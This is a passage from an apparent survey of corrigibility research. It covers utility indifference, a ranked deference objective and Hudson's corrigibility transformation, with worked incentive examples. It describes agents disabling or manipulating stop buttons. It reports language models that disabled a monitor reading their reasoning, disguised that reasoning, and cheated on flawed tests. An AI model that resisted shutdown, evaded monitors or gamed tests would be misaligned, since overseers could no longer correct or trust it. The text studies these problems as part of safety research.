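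The argument is weaker for a robot whose uncertainty will last. A warehouse robot that meets new goods every week, and can't easily predict what people think of them, has a reason to keep listening to people. The argument also depends on the agent being able to resist shutdown without much difficulty or loss. Neither point reduces the risk from an agent that can resist shutdown and is confident in a mistaken view of what people want.

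### Utility indifference

Another approach is to leave the agent's goal alone and remove its interest in whether an override happens. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI wired to explosives as a last resort. If the AI counts an explosion as no worse than carrying on, it has no reason to seize the detonator. The designers can arrange this without understanding the AI's utility function u. In worlds where the event happens, they replace u with

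u − U₁ + U₀

where U₁ and U₀ are the expected utilities with and without the event, given the same history up to that point. The agent then makes the same decisions beforehand, however likely the event is.

In the warehouse, only one amount of compensation exactly offset a shutdown in the rain. Soares and colleagues point out that nearby amounts may also work when interfering with the button reduces the robot's reward. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the robot and there is a 50% chance of a shutdown. The robot can change this chance to 10% or 90%, but finishing the job is then worth only 9. It leaves the button alone if a shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering takes only 0.1 off the job's value, this range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. A fixed amount would still become wrong as soon as the robot's prospects changed. Indifference avoids this by recalculating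 the compensation as the robot learns and acts.

But an indifferent agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, and Soares and colleagues show that this creates a new incentive. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

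The agent also won't give up anything to make sure that machines it builds can be shut down. Carey finds a related weakness in a simple version that calculates the compensation only when the agent reaches the button. That agent lets people stop it if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button for even a tiny gain. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) builds a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, and proves that it works in a large set of worlds that contain no force strong enough to break it.

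An indifferent agent does not use what an override could reveal about the task reward. Before a press, it plans as if none will come, and afterwards it follows a separate utility function for shutting down. If the attendant stops the robot because it is handling glass badly, the robot will restart with a task utility function that still assigns 0.8 to that handling, until someone finds the error and changes the function.

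### A separate objective for deference

Some newer designs reward deference directly and keep that reward apart from the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deference and access to the switch are the first two of five terms, ranked in this order:

- waiting for human approval
- keeping the off switch usable
- telling the truth
- avoiding irreversible effects
- doing the task

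The approval term is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and a task utility between −1 and 1, acting without approval lowers this term by 14 points. The agent could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task, so it waits. It waits even when it is 95% sure that the human will make a mistake, whereas the robot in the off-switch game might go ahead.

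The proof of this for a single decision is straightforward, but the guarantee for many rounds applies in far fewer cases than it seems to. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted terms' maximum sizes. One of those margins is smaller than the weight on irreversible effects, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ gives little weight to anything beyond the next step. Even at γ = 0.1, the bound on the chance of a failure grows about tenfold with every extra round, so it is of little use for long tasks unless the errors in the learned terms are tiny.

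A refusal doesn't change the agent's task term, because the approval term gives +1 for waiting whether the human agrees or refuses. The agent could propose the same bad action every day and wait each time. Designers would have to train the task term separately, for example on human ratings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that an agent can meet the conditions for deference and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, the paper assumes an overseer who always stops the agent when stopping is better on the available information.

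Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an existing goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any shutdown or goal update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. The new goal then scores each action by what the agent predicts it would achieve if it refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them:

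R_C = Q(s, action while refusing) + δ if the agent accepts

The agent maximises only this immediate score. Suppose a robot could go straight to its target or first disable the stop button.

| Choice | Original value | Transformed value, with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |
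| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and accepts any stop on the way. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, without loss of performance before the first update request, and that the agent lets people interrupt an action partway through. The proof doesn't cover ways of blocking updates that don't lower the agent's reward. The agent must also learn what happens when it refuses an update, so during training some of its "accept" actions have to refuse instead, which carries the same risk as a stop button that sometimes fails.

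In a grid with two kinds of off switch, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended. Four alternatives, including rewarding the agent for updates and hard-coding it to accept them, almost never produced the intended behavior. In a second grid, where a supervisor corrected agents that picked unripe fruit, a large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation.

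Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flawed tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass the tests and they knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The experiment tested instructions in a prompt, so it doesn't show what training on the transformed goal would do.

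The models still cheated in 92% of cases, compared with 87% before. The design should have this result, since it scores actions as if no shutdown would occur and leaves the original goal unchanged. The models could learn from the threat of shutdown that their overseers objected to cheating, but the transformed goal gave them no reason to use that information. To stop the cheating, someone would have to send an update that corrected the goal.
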